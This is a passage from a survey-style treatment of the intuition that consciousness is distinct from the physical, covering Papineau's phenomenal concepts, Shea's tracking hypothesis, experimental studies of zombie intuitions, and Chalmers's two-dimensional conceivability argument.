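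He first cites experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and others, which suggest that ordinary physical concepts bring perceptual imagery with them. Cueing people to think in terms of one of the senses affected which properties they listed for a kind of thing, and how quickly and accurately they could verify such properties, such as whether leaves rustle. The results were similar whether or not the experimenters asked people to use imagery. Brain scans also showed activity in perceptual areas during tasks that seemed to require only abstract thought.

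This evidence counts against the view that thinking with physical concepts feels like nothing. It is less of a problem for Papineau, who only needs to claim that thinking about nociceptive activity doesn't cause pain. A neuroscientist thinking about it may picture branching cells, but picturing them doesn't hurt. The comparison with water doesn't remove this difference. Someone thinking about water may imagine something wet, but she has no water in her head, whereas Jones, when he thinks about his ache, has the ache itself or an imagined version of it.

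Shea also objects that people can think about an experience without having or imagining it. For example, someone's thought "I am not now having a red experience in perception or imagination" can be true. Papineau's 2002 account implied that using the concept of a red experience always brings one on, in which case the thought could never be true.

### Derived concepts

Papineau had already conceded this point in 2007, after the philosopher Tim Crane and others pressed it. His reply begins with an ordinary perceptual concept. Someone who has seen a bird in her garden can later think "that bird must nest near here" without seeing or picturing it. Papineau suggests that she has copied what she knows about the bird from a sensory template into a non-sensory file, which refers to the same bird and which she can use without imagery. He thinks this ability probably arose with language, because speakers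 need to keep track of things they have only heard about.

Papineau thinks people can do the same with experiences. Once Mary has seen something red, she can create a file for the experience, and when she uses the file she can truly think that she is neither having nor imagining that experience. He calls this a phenomenally derived concept. Suppose instead that someone shows her a piece of coloured paper without telling her its colour. She can still think "I am not having *that* experience now" without knowing which of her old concepts applies to it, so she can't be using one of the scientific concepts she had in the room.

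Contrary to what Shea says, Papineau still explained the intuition by how the two kinds of concept feel, but only for thoughts about an experience that bring on a version of it. He gave up only the claim that people who have had an experience undergo a version of it whenever they think about it. He therefore concluded that the intuition of distinctness shouldn't arise when someone uses a derived concept.

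Shea doubts that restricting the explanation in this way can work. The intuition is especially strong when a philosopher stares at a red folder and wonders how *this* could be brain activity. But if a vivid experience were enough to cause the intuition, Shea says, we would also resist the thought that *that* redness is a property of the folder's surface, and we don't. The comparison is loose, however, because we can accept that the folder's surface is red without accepting that redness is identical with some physical property, and we may well resist an identity of that sort more.

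### Sundström's counterexamples

On Papineau's account, a physicalist who thinks about pain without any imagery should feel no resistance to identifying it with nociceptive activity. Papineau says this seems to him to fit the facts, but Sundström doubts it. It does seem unlikely that physicalism becomes easy to believe whenever one stops imagining a pain. Papineau could perhaps answer that people remember how absurd the identity seemed a moment earlier, but his explanation would then need a further part.

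Sundström thinks a worse problem is that the account predicts the intuition in cases where people don't have it. Suppose Jones thinks of pain once with a sensory template and once with the derived file, and considers whether he has thought of the same experience both times. One way of thinking feels like pain and the other doesn't, so the account predicts that pain will seem distinct from itself. But it may be obvious to Jones that the experience is the same.

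In Sundström's other example, which doesn't involve derived concepts, he attends to the off-white background of a document on his screen and wonders whether his brother's most salient current experience is of the same type as his own. Thinking about his own experience comes with a sensation of off-white, but he can think about his brother's without imagining anything, since he has no idea what it is. He doubts that the two experiences are the same, but he doesn't feel that they couldn't be. Sundström distinguishes between lacking the conviction that two concepts refer to one thing and having an instinctive conviction that they don't. The intuition of distinctness is the second of these, and Papineau's account predicts it in this case, where Sundström has only doubt.

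Papineau replied in 2010 that Sundström may be wrong about what happens in his own mind. Sundström may be imagining off-white without noticing when he thinks about his brother's experience, or he may be thinking about his own experience without activating it. Kammerer (2018), in *Is the Antipathetic Fallacy Responsible for the Intuition*, rejects the second suggestion because Sundström stipulated that he was looking at the screen. But he agrees that Sundström might be imagining his brother's experience without noticing, so the example isn't decisive.

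Kammerer designs new cases to prevent this reply. In the basic set-up, he sits beside his sister in front of a television that shows coloured shapes, such as a red triangle and then a blue square. He presses a button to change the picture but can't predict what will come next. This should make it harder to say that he has been imagining the right colour all along. Kammerer concludes that the antipathetic fallacy doesn't explain the intuition of distinctness.

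A simpler difference between Sundström's example and the case of the brain is that "my brother's most salient current experience" describes its object as an experience, whereas "nociceptive activity" does not. This may be why only the second seems to leave the feeling out, even if neither comes with any imagery. If so, the intuition depends on how the physical concept describes its object rather than on how it feels to use the concept. That would bring the explanation closer to Levine's, since the complaint would be that we can't tell from the description that the activity hurts.

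Sundström doesn't think his objections show that physicalism is false. In his view, a physicalist who can't find the right illusion may still say, as Nagel does, that our present concepts are inadequate.

### Concepts that fail to merge

Papineau also considers explanations that don't depend on imagery. Western culture has long been dualist, and Richard Rorty thought that people who grew up with materialism would find nothing puzzling in it. The psychologist Paul Bloom attributes dualism to separate mental systems for thinking about minds and about physical objects. Papineau objects that the system for minds would handle all mental states, including beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about, but he finds no strong intuition that someone's unspoken belief that Jack stole the tarts must be non-physical.

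Andrew Melnyk suggests that the intuition persists because the brain stores phenomenal and physical concepts in different areas and so can't combine them. When a woman learns that her neighbour Clemens is Mark Twain, she can put what she knew about each into one mental file. But a physicalist who accepts that pain is nociceptive activity goes on using two files, and this makes her feel that something is wrong.

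Papineau points out that concepts of colours and textures are presumably also stored in sensory areas, yet we don't seem to resist the claim that redness is a way of reflecting light. Melnyk answers that we do resist it, but don't count this as a separate problem because we attribute it to the difficulty of identifying the *experience* of red with anything physical. Papineau leaves the question to experiment and allows that several causes may act together.

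### Shea's hypothesis about tracking

Shea agrees that the two concepts fail to merge, but he attributes this to a practical limitation, not to where the brain stores them. People enrich a concept by following the things it applies to. Someone who identifies an animal as a cat because it is furry and miaows might keep watching it, stroke it, and learn that it purrs. She doesn't have to hear it miaow again, because she knows it is the same animal. She can now also identify cats by their purring. Following something can also reveal that two concepts apply to it, as when she meets an entertaining talker at a party and later finds the same man silent in a corner.

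We can't do this with our own experiences. Jones can recognise his ache each time it returns, and if physicalism is true, he thereby recognises a physical state. He can also learn what usually causes it. But the state is one of a great many in his head, and he can't follow it closely enough to find out what else is true of it. When a scientist shows him a recording of firing rates, he can't see how the recording could be another way of picking out the ache. So he lacks the sort of evidence that normally persuades people that two concepts refer to one thing, and his concepts of the ache and the firing rates remain unconnected.

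Shea's hypothesis also avoids Chalmers's dilemma. It needs only a concept that people apply to an inner state without inference and can't easily enrich, and we can describe that in physical terms. Shea thinks the same limitation could arise for a state that isn't conscious. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they don't see, a condition called blindsight. Such a patient might learn to report a horizontal slot in front of him without experiencing it.

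### Bateson and the chromosomes

Shea draws an analogy with the geneticist William Bateson. By the early twentieth century, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri had proposed that chromosomes are the basis of heredity. Bateson knew about heredity from breeding experiments, and he had a concept of chromosomes. But he disliked working with microscopes and had no close colleague skilled at studying cells. In a 1916 review, he allowed others to say that chromosomes "carried" hereditary factors, but he called it "inconceivable" that particles of chromatin, the material of chromosomes, could have the powers such factors must have.

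Shea points out that if we replace chromatin with the brain and heredity with experience, Bateson's words read like a modern objection to materialism. Shea thinks Bateson found the identity inconceivable because he couldn't observe chromosomes in detail or manipulate them, and so couldn't connect them with what he knew about breeding. Bateson eventually accepted the chromosome theory.

Bateson's case shows that a well-informed person can find a true identity inconceivable, but it is less clear that tracking was the obstacle. He complained that particles of chromatin were indistinguishable from one another and almost uniform under any known test, so he couldn't see how they could confer all the properties of life. He lacked an explanation, which the structure of DNA later did much to supply, so Levine could use the example as easily as Shea does.

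The case of water also causes trouble for Shea. Most people who are comfortable with the idea that water is H2O learned it from reading or from a teacher, and have never followed a sample through a laboratory. If testimony is enough for water, Shea has to say why it isn't enough for pain. He may answer that these people could follow a sample if they wanted to, and can understand how chemists do it. Sundström's distinction between doubt and conviction raises a further difficulty. A lack of evidence that two concepts refer to one thing would explain why Jones isn't sure that his ache is nociceptive activity, but it doesn't so easily explain why he feels that it can't be.

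### The test Shea proposes

Shea's hypothesis has the advantage of making a prediction. If the intuition persists because people can't follow their own experiences, it should weaken when they can. Someone who watches a recording of her own brain activity while looking at something red can see how the activity changes as the experience comes and goes. Scalp electrodes and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field, show precisely when the activity happens, while fMRI and PET scans are better at showing where. She can also intervene with a magnetic pulse to the visual part of her brain, which can make her see flashes of light. She then knows the effect both from physiology and from her own experience.

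Shea says that psychologists and neuroscientists tend not to find the intuition compelling, but he has only anecdotes for this. Their training may have changed their minds, or people without the intuition may be more likely to choose those careers. He therefore proposes to divide people with no background in the subject into two matched groups. One group would observe and alter their own brain activity while having the experiences. The other would learn an equal amount about experience from scientific descriptions alone, like Mary in her room. Shea expects the intuition to weaken more in the first group, though he allows that scientific knowledge might weaken it somewhat in the second.

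The comparison would separate Shea's explanation from the simpler idea that people lose the intuition as they learn more science. It would also bear on Papineau's account, because thinking about red would still feel different from thinking about neurons after the training. If that difference alone sustains the intuition, the training shouldn't weaken it. A dualist could accept either result, because her view also allows the activity and the experience to occur together. She could say that people who see this every day get used to it.

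## Who has the intuition and what experiments say about its causes

Shea suggests that neuroscientists tend not to feel the intuition of contingency, but he has only anecdotes as evidence. Other researchers have surveyed philosophers and people with no training in philosophy, but few asked about the intuition itself. The intuition that Jones's C-fibres could have fired without hurting him is about metaphysical possibility. Whether science can explain his pain and whether he has a soul are separate questions. Nagel, for example, believes that zombies are impossible but that nobody can yet explain why. Someone else may believe in souls on religious grounds without ever having wondered what a physical copy of Jones would feel.

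### What philosophers say about zombies

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Its question about zombies, listed in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, offered three answers. Of the roughly 1,600 people who answered it, 16.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are inconceivable, 36.5 per cent that they are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and 24.4 per cent that they are metaphysically possible. The other 22.5 per cent gave a different answer.

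This measures what philosophers believe is metaphysically possible, which can differ from how things seem to them. A physicalist like Papineau, who feels that pain is distinct from brain activity but rejects the idea, would choose the same answer as a physicalist without that feeling. The share who have the intuition could therefore be much larger than 24.4 per cent. Non-physicalists made up 32.1 per cent of those who answered a separate question about the mind, so some of them evidently don't say that zombies are possible.

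Philosophers surveyed in both 2009 and 2020 moved slightly towards thinking that zombies are possible. If physicalists' explanations of the intuition were persuading people to give it up, we would expect a shift the other way.

### Whether people think pain is brain activity

Chalmers's "meta-problem" of consciousness is the task of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. He tentatively assumes that most people have the relevant intuitions, though he admits that psychologists have collected surprisingly little data on them. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine replies that we should take just as seriously the possibility that some people don't have them at all.

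Díaz's *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* reports four studies that tested this with paid volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short tasks. In the first, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in one region of the brain, the dorsal posterior insula, and that where in the region the activity occurs determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar text about water and H2O. On a six-point scale, 81 per cent agreed that the activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain "is just neural activity" in that region. Their average ratings for pain did not differ significantly from those for water.

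Reading the text might have persuaded the earlier participants to agree, so Díaz gave another 64 people the full text, half of it or none. The amount they read made no significant difference. 81 per cent agreed with one statement about pain and 77 per cent with the other, but this time people agreed more readily with the statements about water than with those about pain.

Agreement fell in the third study, where 60 people read that pain is subjective, that neural activity is objective, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Of these people, 47 per cent agreed that the activity fully explains pain and 57 per cent that pain is just the activity. Some of those who disagreed wrote that pain is more than neural activity, and about as many wrote that scientists don't yet know enough about the brain. Díaz warns against relying heavily on this count, because the people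 who sorted the answers often disagreed with each other.

Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread. His results suggest that many people will accept an identity between pain and brain activity if nobody first tells them that it is controversial. But he asked about identity and explanation, not about what could have been the case. The early identity theorists believed that pain is a brain process but might not have been one. Díaz's participants could likewise have had the intuition of contingency while agreeing that pain is just neural activity.

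In the fourth study, with 119 people, Díaz looked for causes of resistance to reducing pain to brain activity. Díaz combined four ratings into one measure of this resistance, on which 41 per cent of participants scored above the midpoint and 48 per cent below it. People who thought the science in the text was good or complete resisted less. A tendency to reflect and a tendency to attend to one's own feelings made no significant difference. Díaz infers that people resist because they doubt the science, not because of anything they notice about experience.

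That inference is less certain than the finding, because people who already think that pain can't be brain activity may rate the science as poor for that reason. Díaz considered this and found that attention to one's own feelings did not account for the link between ratings of the science and resistance. But he measured that attention with questions such as whether being in touch with emotions is essential, and someone can care little about emotions and still know what a toothache is like. If everyone who has been in pain knows what pain is like, that knowledge can't explain why some people resist more than others, but it may still be part of why anyone resists.

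### The word "zombie"

Fischer and Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, propose that part of the intuition comes from the word "zombie". In a sample of American English, over 80 per cent of the word's occurrences referred to the Hollywood monster, which has a rotting body, attacks people and has no conscious experience. A philosopher who says that her zombies look and act just like us has ruled out the rotting and the attacks. But people infer these features from the word automatically, and they can't completely suppress the ones that don't fit, especially when they need to keep another, the lack of experience. Normally they would infer from a human body and human behaviour that a creature is conscious, but the word makes them more inclined to infer that it isn't.

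In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma asked lay people how conceivable and how contradictory a zombie case was. People who understood both words should have given opposite answers, but the two sets of answers had no significant negative correlation. A quarter of participants were neutral on both questions, and another quarter agreed with both or disagreed with both. So Fischer and Sytsma dropped the word "conceivable" and adapted a test from Chalmers, in which someone imagines a situation, supposes that it is actual, and judges whether a description is true of it.

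In the main experiment, participants read about future scientists who scan a person and build an exact physical copy. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves the same, but "all is dark inside". About half of the participants read the word "zombie" for the copy, and the others read "duplicate". All participants then rated statements about the copy, such as that it would be capable of having conscious experiences. They were native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy, and they had come for a free personality test. Of the 638 who met these conditions, 247 remained after Fischer and Sytsma excluded those who failed attention and comprehension checks. Fischer and Sytsma report that the exclusions didn't affect the key findings.

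People who read "duplicate" tended to agree that the copy would be conscious, while people who read "zombie" were neutral on average, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those who read "zombie" also agreed more with statements like "would move slowly and have a lifeless face", although the text said that the copy behaved just like the original person. The other main finding in *All is Dark Inside* (Liu, 2022) was that most participants could not conceive of philosophical zombies, as the test measured this, when the text called them duplicates.

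Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, doubts that the word "zombie" matters much to the argument. Philosophers made the same argument for years with other labels, such as Block's "absent qualia" and Keith Campbell's "imitation man", and it seemed no less effective. Kripke's version doesn't mention zombies either. The experiment shows that the word affects lay readers, but something else must explain why someone finds it possible that C-fibres could fire without pain, or that Jones's brain state could have felt like a tickle.

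It is also unclear which kind of possibility the participants had in mind. Frankish (2022) thinks that people trying to conceive of zombies must be ready to imagine different laws of nature, as they would to imagine a duplicate of fire that doesn't burn. Nothing in the experiment told participants to do this, and Frankish suspects that the word "duplicate" encourages them to keep the laws as they are. If so, they were judging what is possible under the actual laws of nature. A property dualist who believes that zombies are metaphysically possible, but that a law of nature links brains to experiences, would also expect the scientists' copy to be conscious.

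Frankish notes that, in his experience, lay people often take physicalism to mean that mental states depend on physical ones, not that they are physical. In Díaz's studies too, someone who agreed that pain is "just" neural activity may have meant only that the activity is enough to produce the pain.

### Whether lay people have the philosophers' concept of experience

If lay people don't think about experience the way philosophers do, there may be no lay version of the intuition to measure. In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported evidence that lay people don't think about it that way. According to Díaz, the two researchers asked philosophers and lay people whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers denied both. Lay people generally agreed that it could see red but tended to deny that it could feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people don't group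 seeing red and feeling pain together as states that there is something it is like to be in.

Critics reply that "seeing red" can simply mean detecting red, which a camera can do. So lay people might have the philosophers' concept without thinking of it when they hear this phrase. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the 2010 study across cultures and argue that the concept is not widespread. They therefore question whom Chalmers means by "we" when he asks why we think there is a problem of consciousness.

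Fischer and Sytsma's experiment included the statement that there is something it would feel like to be the copy, which is how Nagel and many philosophers after him describe being conscious. Many people who agreed that the copy would have experiences, feelings and sensations were neutral about this statement, although on the philosophers' reading it follows from the other three. Their answers to those three were consistent with one another, so they seem to have some ordinary idea of conscious experience that the philosophers' phrase apparently didn't express for them.

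These studies don't measure judgements of metaphysical possibility. Someone may deny that a robot feels pain because it has no nerves, and still be certain that an exact copy of Jones would feel pain. So people can deny that robots feel pain without having any intuition of contingency. The studies are indirectly relevant to the intuition because they raise the question of what people are thinking about when they answer. Lay people and philosophers gave similar answers about whether the robot felt pain, so this question is more pressing for colours.

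### What people think science can explain

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked people whether science could one day fully explain various mental phenomena. Gleiser (2017) reports that people thought depth perception and touch would be much easier for science to explain than pride or love at first sight. Díaz adds that the more people associated a phenomenon with subjective experience, the less they expected science to explain it.

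People may be responding here to how personal a phenomenon is, as Gottlieb's later work suggests, rather than to Levine's explanatory gap, which this resembles. Touch and love both have a feel, so Levine's question about why a physical state should feel one way and not another applies equally to both. Gottlieb's thesis, *Can we explain the human mind and experience?*, finds that people trust their own first-person knowledge over science about highly personal parts of their lives, such as falling in love and having a child. A woman may think that no scientist could tell her what it was like to have her daughter, without supposing that her brain could have been in the same state while she felt nothing.

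Sytsma and Ozdemir also point out that the average answer was above the midpoint for the vast majority of the items. People thought some experiences were harder to explain than others, but on the whole they expected science to explain them.

### Separate systems for minds and mechanisms

In 2006, Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack proposed that people think about minds and about mechanisms with separate systems that compete with each other. On this view, it is hard to think of someone as a person in pain and as an arrangement of cells at the same time. The two descriptions then seem not to fit together, whether or not they are true of the same thing. In a paper with Andreas Roepstorff, Jack argues that people have a specialised system for thinking about phenomenal states, and that the popular idea of a hard problem is a cognitive illusion, a by-product of that system.

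Papineau objects that Bloom's system for minds would also cover beliefs. A system specialised for phenomenal states would avoid this objection, because it need not cover beliefs. Doggett and Stoljar's objection to Nagel's footnote is also weaker here, because two competing systems could still work together with some effort.

Díaz's results are harder to reconcile with the proposal. If nearly everyone has two competing systems, nearly everyone should have difficulty identifying pain with brain activity, but about four in five people in his first two studies agreed that pain is brain activity. Robbins and Jack could answer that people can agree with a sentence without thinking hard about pain or neurons, and that the difficulty appears only when they try to think about both. This would fit the lower agreement in the third study, where the text drew attention to the contrast. But that text also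 said the matter was controversial, which could have lowered agreement by itself.

Competition would also have to explain both why people find pain hard to explain and why they feel that one state could have occurred without the other. When two thoughts are hard to hold together, a person may fail to see how they are connected, but that feeling requires a further step.

### Dualism and essentialism

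The psychologist Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, traces the hard problem to two biases. One is dualism, the intuition that the mind is distinct from the body. The other is essentialism, the idea that an essence within a person's body makes her who she is.

Berent uses intuitive dualism and essentialism to explain why some experiences seem to transform a person. People associate seeing colour with the eyes, so it seems to belong to the body and therefore to be able to affect a person's essence. Knowing how colour vision works seems much less bodily, so gaining that knowledge shouldn't seem to change a person as much. This would explain why people think something important happens to Mary when she first sees red.

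If Berent is right that colour experience seems more bodily to people than knowledge does, the intuition of contingency is harder to explain by dualism alone. On that explanation, beliefs and knowledge should seem the easiest states to separate from the brain, but philosophers usually find it easier to imagine a zombie that lacks feelings than one that lacks beliefs. Berent's account is about whether an experience would transform someone, which it could do even if it were necessarily identical with a brain state.

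Berent's later article, *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, discusses zombies directly and suggests that the intuition about them may reflect psychological biases rather than the nature of consciousness. It also notes that philosophers who think consciousness is an illusion and those who think it is real agree that people see it as distinct from the physical. Díaz's first two studies cast doubt on that assumption.

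Intuitive dualism is closer to a belief in souls than to the intuition of contingency. Someone who thinks that each person has a soul may expect a copied body to lack one, and so may readily accept that the copy has no experiences. But they are then predicting what would happen if scientists built the copy, which is different from judging what is metaphysically possible.

### Whether untrained answers matter

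A defender of the zombie argument can object that such surveys are irrelevant, just as nobody would test Goldbach's conjecture by asking the public whether it seems true. As Fischer and Sytsma describe Chalmers's method, a thinker judges whether she can imagine a case, endorses the judgement on reflection, and then looks for hidden incoherence and other reasons to withdraw it. Survey participants who came to a website for a personality test have at most begun this process. Many participants in Fischer and Sytsma's own preliminary study seemed not to have a firm grasp of "conceivable" or "contradictory", which supports the objection.

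The usual reply is that philosophers themselves appeal to common opinion. Chalmers has claimed that most people tend to report such intuitions, "at least among reflective people in contemporary Western cultures". On Byrne's reading, Kripke needs most of us to agree at first glance that C-fibres could have fired without pain. Whether most of us do is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by consulting one another. An argument that relies only on what survives long reflection avoids this problem, but its proponents should then stop citing how natural the intuition is.

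Díaz found no significant link between people's scores on a test of reflection and their resistance to identifying pain with brain activity. But the test consisted of four short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place (second, not first). Getting these right shows that someone checks her first thoughts, but not that she has worked through the arguments for and against zombies.

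Philosophers have thought carefully about zombies, and the 2020 survey shows that they still disagree. Far more of them find zombies conceivable than inconceivable, so reflection doesn't generally remove the impression that the description is coherent. But more chose "conceivable but not metaphysically possible" than "metaphysically possible". Philosophers also aren't a neutral sample, since people who find the problem gripping are presumably more likely to study it, and they learn it from teachers who use these examples.

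A better study would explain the difference between nomological and metaphysical possibility to people who have never studied philosophy, check that they understood it, and then ask whether Jones's exact brain state could have occurred without his pain. It would have to avoid the word "zombie" and any suggestion that experts disagree. But the explanation might need examples of laws of nature that could have been different, and these could lead participants to think of the link between brain and pain as another such law.

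## From what can be conceived to what is possible

A survey can measure how many people find zombies conceivable or possible, but not whether they are right. Opponents of physicalism therefore need an argument from what we can conceive to what is possible. Let P be the conjunction of all the physical truths about our world, and let Q be a truth about experience, for example that Jones has a toothache at six o'clock. The simplest version goes as follows.

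1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P without Q is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Few philosophers dispute step 3, since physicalism is the view that the physical facts necessitate all the others. Chalmers notes in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* that a physicalist about our world can accept that some other world has all our physical facts and extra, non-physical experiences as well. We can exclude such worlds by letting P include the statement that nothing else exists. Chalmers also points out that the argument doesn't depend on zombies, because it is enough to conceive of a physical duplicate of Jones who, for a moment, sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background.

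Step 2 fails as it stands, because some necessary truths are a posteriori. Reasoning alone can't rule out that water is not H2O, so in that sense it is conceivable, even though it is impossible. A physicalist can say that P without Q is also conceivable but impossible. Kripke answered by asking what could produce a similar illusion of possibility in the case of pain. Chalmers looks instead for a more careful principle that the water example doesn't refute.

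### Two ways of applying a word to a possible world

In a world like Putnam's Twin Earth, XYZ fills the lakes. If our world turned out to be like that, we would have to say that water is XYZ. But given that the water in our world is H2O, XYZ is not water, and the lakes in that other world contain something that only resembles it.

Two-dimensional semantics gives each term two intensions, which are rules for what the term refers to in each possible world. The primary intension gives the term's reference in a world if that world is the actual one. The secondary intension gives its reference in a world treated as a way things might have been, holding fixed what our own world is like. The table applies both to "water is H2O", assuming that "H2O" refers to the same compound throughout.

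| World | "Water", if this world is actual | "Water", if this world is only a way things might have been | "Water is H2O", by primary intension | "Water is H2O", by secondary intension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours, with H2O in the lakes | H2O | H2O | true | true |
| XYZ in the lakes, H2O only in comets | XYZ | H2O | false | true |
| H2O in the lakes, XYZ only in comets | H2O | H2O | true | true |

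We need evidence to know that water is H2O because the primary intension of "water is H2O" is false in one row. Its secondary intension is true in every row, and would be in any others we added, so water could not have been anything else. Chalmers calls a sentence primarily possible if its primary intension is true in some world, and secondarily possible if its secondary intension is. Secondary possibility is ordinary metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H2O" is therefore primarily possible but not secondarily possible.

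On this account, someone who conceives that water is not H2O is conceiving of a real possibility, a world with XYZ in its lakes. She is mistaken only if she describes it as a world where water is not H2O. This resembles Kripke's account of heat, and Chalmers thinks all the standard examples of a posteriori necessity have the same structure. He therefore proposes that conceivability entails primary possibility, a principle that none of those examples contradicts.

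Strictly, a primary intension applies to a world with a marked person and time, because what "water" refers to depends on which lakes are around the speaker. For a similar reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* includes in P an indication of where the thinker is.

### What counts as conceivable

A statement is prima facie conceivable for someone if she can't rule it out by reasoning alone when she first considers it. It is ideally conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. The denial of a theorem with a long proof is prima facie conceivable for most people, but it is not ideally conceivable. Chalmers applies this distinction to Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture and its negation are both prima facie conceivable, but we have no reason to think that both would survive ideal reasoning.

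These are forms of negative conceivability, since they concern only what reasoning fails to rule out. A statement is positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true, as most of us can with "there is a flying pig". Ideal positive conceivability also requires that one could fill in any further details of the situation without exposing a contradiction, and that ideal reflection would still show the statement to be true in it.

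People who know some chemistry may object that they cannot conceive of water that isn't H2O, but only of something similar. They are using what Chalmers calls secondary conceivability, which depends on empirical facts. He sets it aside because a physicalist who thinks that pain is a brain state could use it to deny that zombies are conceivable. Chalmers relies instead on primary conceivability, which concerns what may turn out to be true of our own world and can be judged by reasoning alone.

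His principle is that ideal primary conceivability entails primary possibility. It has a positive and a negative version. The negative version is at least as strong, because it implies that anything ideal reasoning does not rule out is possible.

Some critics say that zombies are conceivable only negatively. To imagine a zombie positively, one would have to imagine its body and then its lack of experience, and these critics don't see what imagining that lack would involve. Chalmers replies that we have no trouble imagining a world without angels. It is harder to know whether zombies are ideally conceivable, since none of us is an ideal reasoner. Chalmers answers that we still know some things about ideal reasoning, for instance that it would rule out 0 = 1. For zombies in particular, he argues that physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged, affect each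 other and change. He says such facts could entail facts about experience only if our concepts of experience were concepts of a functional role, and he thinks they are not.

### The argument and its exit

With these definitions, and with "conceivable" now meaning ideally and primarily conceivable, the argument becomes this.

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If P without Q is conceivable, then it is primarily possible.
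3. If P without Q is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P without Q is secondarily possible, then physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Physicalism denies only the secondary possibility of P without Q, so step 3 of the argument has to get from primary to secondary possibility. This would be easy if the primary and secondary intensions of P and Q were the same. Chalmers thinks they are the same for Q because, as Kripke said, whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas XYZ can look like water without being water.

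The two intensions of P may differ. Mass resists acceleration and attracts other mass. Physics describes this role but not the inner nature of the property that plays it. Suppose that in another world a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", plays the same role. If that world turned out to be ours, we would call schmass "mass", and P would be true. But if we hold fixed what mass is in our world, then the other world contains no mass and P is false there. So when we conceive of zombies, we may be conceiving of creatures with the same physical structure as ours but a different inner nature. Such creatures could lack experience even if anything with our structure and our inner nature must have it.

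Russellian monism is the view that the unknown inner nature of matter grounds experience. Bertrand Russell held that we learn only the effects of this nature from perception and only its relations from science. The properties that make it up might be experiences themselves, or they might be "protophenomenal", meaning they aren't experiences but form them when suitably combined. Chalmers says his argument cannot exclude this view. We could count it as a form of physicalism, though he expects many physicalists to reject it because it has so much in common with property dualism.

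Schroer doubts that the two intensions of Q always coincide, but Chalmers thinks the argument works even if they differ. If they do differ, a physical duplicate could lack the feature by which we pick out our experiences, and physicalism about that feature is false unless Russellian monism is true of it.

A supporter of the argument may not be able to rely on Russellian monism. Suppose that certain facts about inner natures necessitate Jones's pain. A review, *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*, asks whether it is a priori that they do. If it isn't, we could conceive of the inner natures without the pain even though this is impossible, which contradicts Chalmers's principle. If it is, a person should be able to decide between various hypotheses about her own inner nature by reasoning alone. A Russellian monist can reply that only someone with concepts of those natures could do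 this, and that we lack those concepts. Cutter argues in *Against the Middle Ground* that the principles behind the zombie argument also support an argument about ghosts, which threatens Russellian monism just as the zombie argument threatens physicalism.

### Bealer's semantic stability

Bealer's notion of semantic stability, which came up in the discussion of phenomenal concepts, separates pain from water in a related way. The word "pain", unlike "water", refers to the same thing however the actual world turns out to be.

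Science can teach us less about what is possible when our terms are stable, meaning that what they mean doesn't depend on the hidden nature of our surroundings. The intuition that water might not have been H2O is unreliable because whether it is true depends on what is in our lakes, which we can't discover by thinking. If "pain" and the relevant physical terms are all stable, the intuition that pain could occur without its physical basis, or the basis without pain, can't be undermined in this way, and the physicalist would have to find some other fault in it.

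Papineau accepts that "pain" is stable but denies that we therefore know pain's essence. He holds that a phenomenal concept uses a pain to refer to pain. If so, we can't make sense of the concept's having referred to anything else. That would be true even if pain were a brain state and the thinker knew nothing about brains, so the concept's stability is no evidence that the thinker knows pain's essence.

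This answer doesn't directly cover Papineau's derived concepts, which contain no experience but seem just as stable. He could reply that a derived concept takes its reference from an earlier concept that contained an experience. With that addition, his answer explains the concept's stability without assuming that pain is non-physical. It doesn't show that pain is physical, and a dualist can accept his account of how the concept refers.

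Papineau also distinguishes this argument from Kripke's. Kripke objects only to the physicalist's failure to explain why the identity of experience with its physical basis seems contingent, not to stable a posteriori identities in general.

### Whether water follows from physics

Chalmers and Jackson support the link between conceivability and possibility by arguing that ordinary truths follow a priori from the complete physical description of the world. Balog sets out Jackson's example, which supposes that water covers 60 per cent of the Earth, in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*.

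1. Water is the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes and oceans around here.
2. H2O is the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes and oceans around here.
3. So water is H2O.
4. H2O covers 60 per cent of the Earth's surface.
5. So water covers 60 per cent of the Earth's surface.

Jackson takes step 1 to be a priori, and he thinks steps 2 and 4 follow from the physical truths. If so, nobody who knew P and reasoned perfectly could suppose that P was true and there was no water. But no physical description seems to play the role for "pain" that "the liquid in the lakes" plays for "water". Jackson and Chalmers conclude that truths about pain don't follow a priori from P, and therefore that P doesn't necessitate them.

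Block and Stalnaker criticised this account of water in 1999. A competent speaker might doubt any such description of water, so step 1 may not be a priori. The physical truths by themselves also don't exclude a second, non-physical liquid that fills the same lakes. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this gave a simpler and better explanation of their observations than supposing that two different things always occur together, and not because they had analysed the word "water". Block and Stalnaker think we can justify an identity between experience and brain activity in the same way.

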